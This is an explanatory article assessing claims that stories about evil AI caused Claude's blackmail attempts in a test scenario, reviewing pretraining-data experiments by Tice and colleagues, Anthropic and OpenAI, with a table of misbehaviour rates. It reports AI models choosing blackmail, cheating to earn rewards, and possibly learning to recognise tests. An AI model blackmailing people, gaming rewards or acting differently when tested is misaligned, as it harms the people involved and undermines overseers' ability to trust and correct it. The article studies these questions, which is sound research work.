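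Some headlines also left out that the explanation was a belief. Slashdot carried a TechCrunch story as *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, which kept the attribution to Anthropic but gave no sign of doubt. The Next Web ran a similar headline, though its article described the explanation as plausible but possibly incomplete. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quoted both the technical report's "most likely" and the statement on X. Someone who read only the headlines would have thought that Anthropic had traced the blackmail to particular stories, but it had not tested this by removing such stories from pretraining.

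### Changing how much a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came much closer to that experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied what the training data said about AI. One model trained on ordinary internet text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent machines and beings. The remaining two trained on the ordinary text plus several million invented documents, about 1 percent of their training data. In one model's documents, AIs faced with a temptation misbehaved, and in the other's they behaved well.

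The team then gave each model thousands of short scenarios and asked it to choose between a good action and a bad one. Some scenarios matched the situations in the invented documents. Others came from an AI safety textbook that the team had kept out of the document-writing process.

| What the model read | Bad choices, scenarios matching the documents | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
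| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Filtering the training data is the most direct test of the claim about causes, and the result supports it. Models trained on less text about AI chose the bad action less often, by 14 points in one set of scenarios and 18 in the other. But the filter removed both stories about evil machines and general discussion of AI, so the experiment cannot show that the stories were responsible. The filtered model also still made many bad choices, which it must have learned from something else or made by guessing.

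Adding stories about misbehaving AIs had a much weaker effect, raising bad choices by 6 points in the matching scenarios and not at all in the textbook ones. The 6-point rise, from 45 to 51 percent, is hard to interpret because a model that chose at random would be wrong half the time. The model could have become worse behaved, or only less able to tell the two actions apart. Some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance, since the team did not have the resources to repeat the training from different random starting points.

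The examples of well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook scenarios. They produced the fall from 45 to 9 percent, and the bad examples did not do comparable harm. A remedy can evidently have a much larger effect than the cause it is supposed to reverse.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely. The model that had read about well-behaved AIs kept a large advantage, but the model that had read about misbehaving AIs now did better than the one that had read only ordinary text. The team suggested that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to correct in later training. But when they added the same kind of documents only near the end of pretraining, the harm survived the later training.

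An earlier Anthropic experiment found a similar pattern. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* describes how researchers trained Claude on invented documents reporting that Claude often cheats to earn rewards. Claude then cheated more, but ordinary safety training removed most of the effect. The AI Futures Project cites this result to argue that pretraining text has only a minor influence on a finished model. It has a reason to prefer that conclusion because it publishes scenarios about dangerous AI, just as an AI company may prefer to trace a model's behavior to other people's writing.

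In March 2026 OpenAI repeated part of Tice and his colleagues' experiment in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, using a more capable model about the size of its o4-mini. After pretraining, it trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs, a second on the same number about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training, mostly in mathematics and coding, but no safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

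On the short scenarios, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than before. In more realistic conversations and tasks, the copy that had read about good AIs and the copy that had read about bad ones usually behaved about equally well. Blackmail was one of the exceptions. OpenAI used a slightly adapted version of Anthropic's scenario, and the copy that had read about good AIs behaved best, followed by the copy that had read about bad AIs and then the copy that had read neither.

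If good stories reduce blackmail because bad stories cause it, more bad stories should have increased it, but they reduced it. This is a serious problem for anyone who infers the cause of blackmail from what reduces it. OpenAI suggested that both sets of documents helped because they drew the model's attention to the question of how an AI should behave. It also said the documents may have taught the model to recognize a test. The positive stories in Anthropic's experiment may have worked in either of these ways. Anthropic could not have detected this, because its baseline model was trained on no extra documents.

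OpenAI's result does not rule out fiction as the cause in Claude's case. All three copies had already been trained on the internet's stories about evil AI in pretraining, so a few more may have added little, and the experiment removed none of them. The result also gives some reason to reconsider a hypothesis that Anthropic had set aside. Behavior improved during reasoning training on every conversational test except blackmail. OpenAI does not say whether blackmail became more common or stayed the same. If it became more common, training in mathematics and coding may be part of the explanation.

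To test the claim about Claude properly, a developer would have to pretrain one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with stories about hostile AI removed but other discussion of AI kept. Both models would then need Claude 4's safety training before taking the blackmail test. To test the critic's alternative, the developer would also need a model pretrained without stories of human blackmail. All this would take a lot of computing. Each model that Tice and his colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, and models of that size cannot yet use tools or follow long documents well enough to work through Kyle's inbox.
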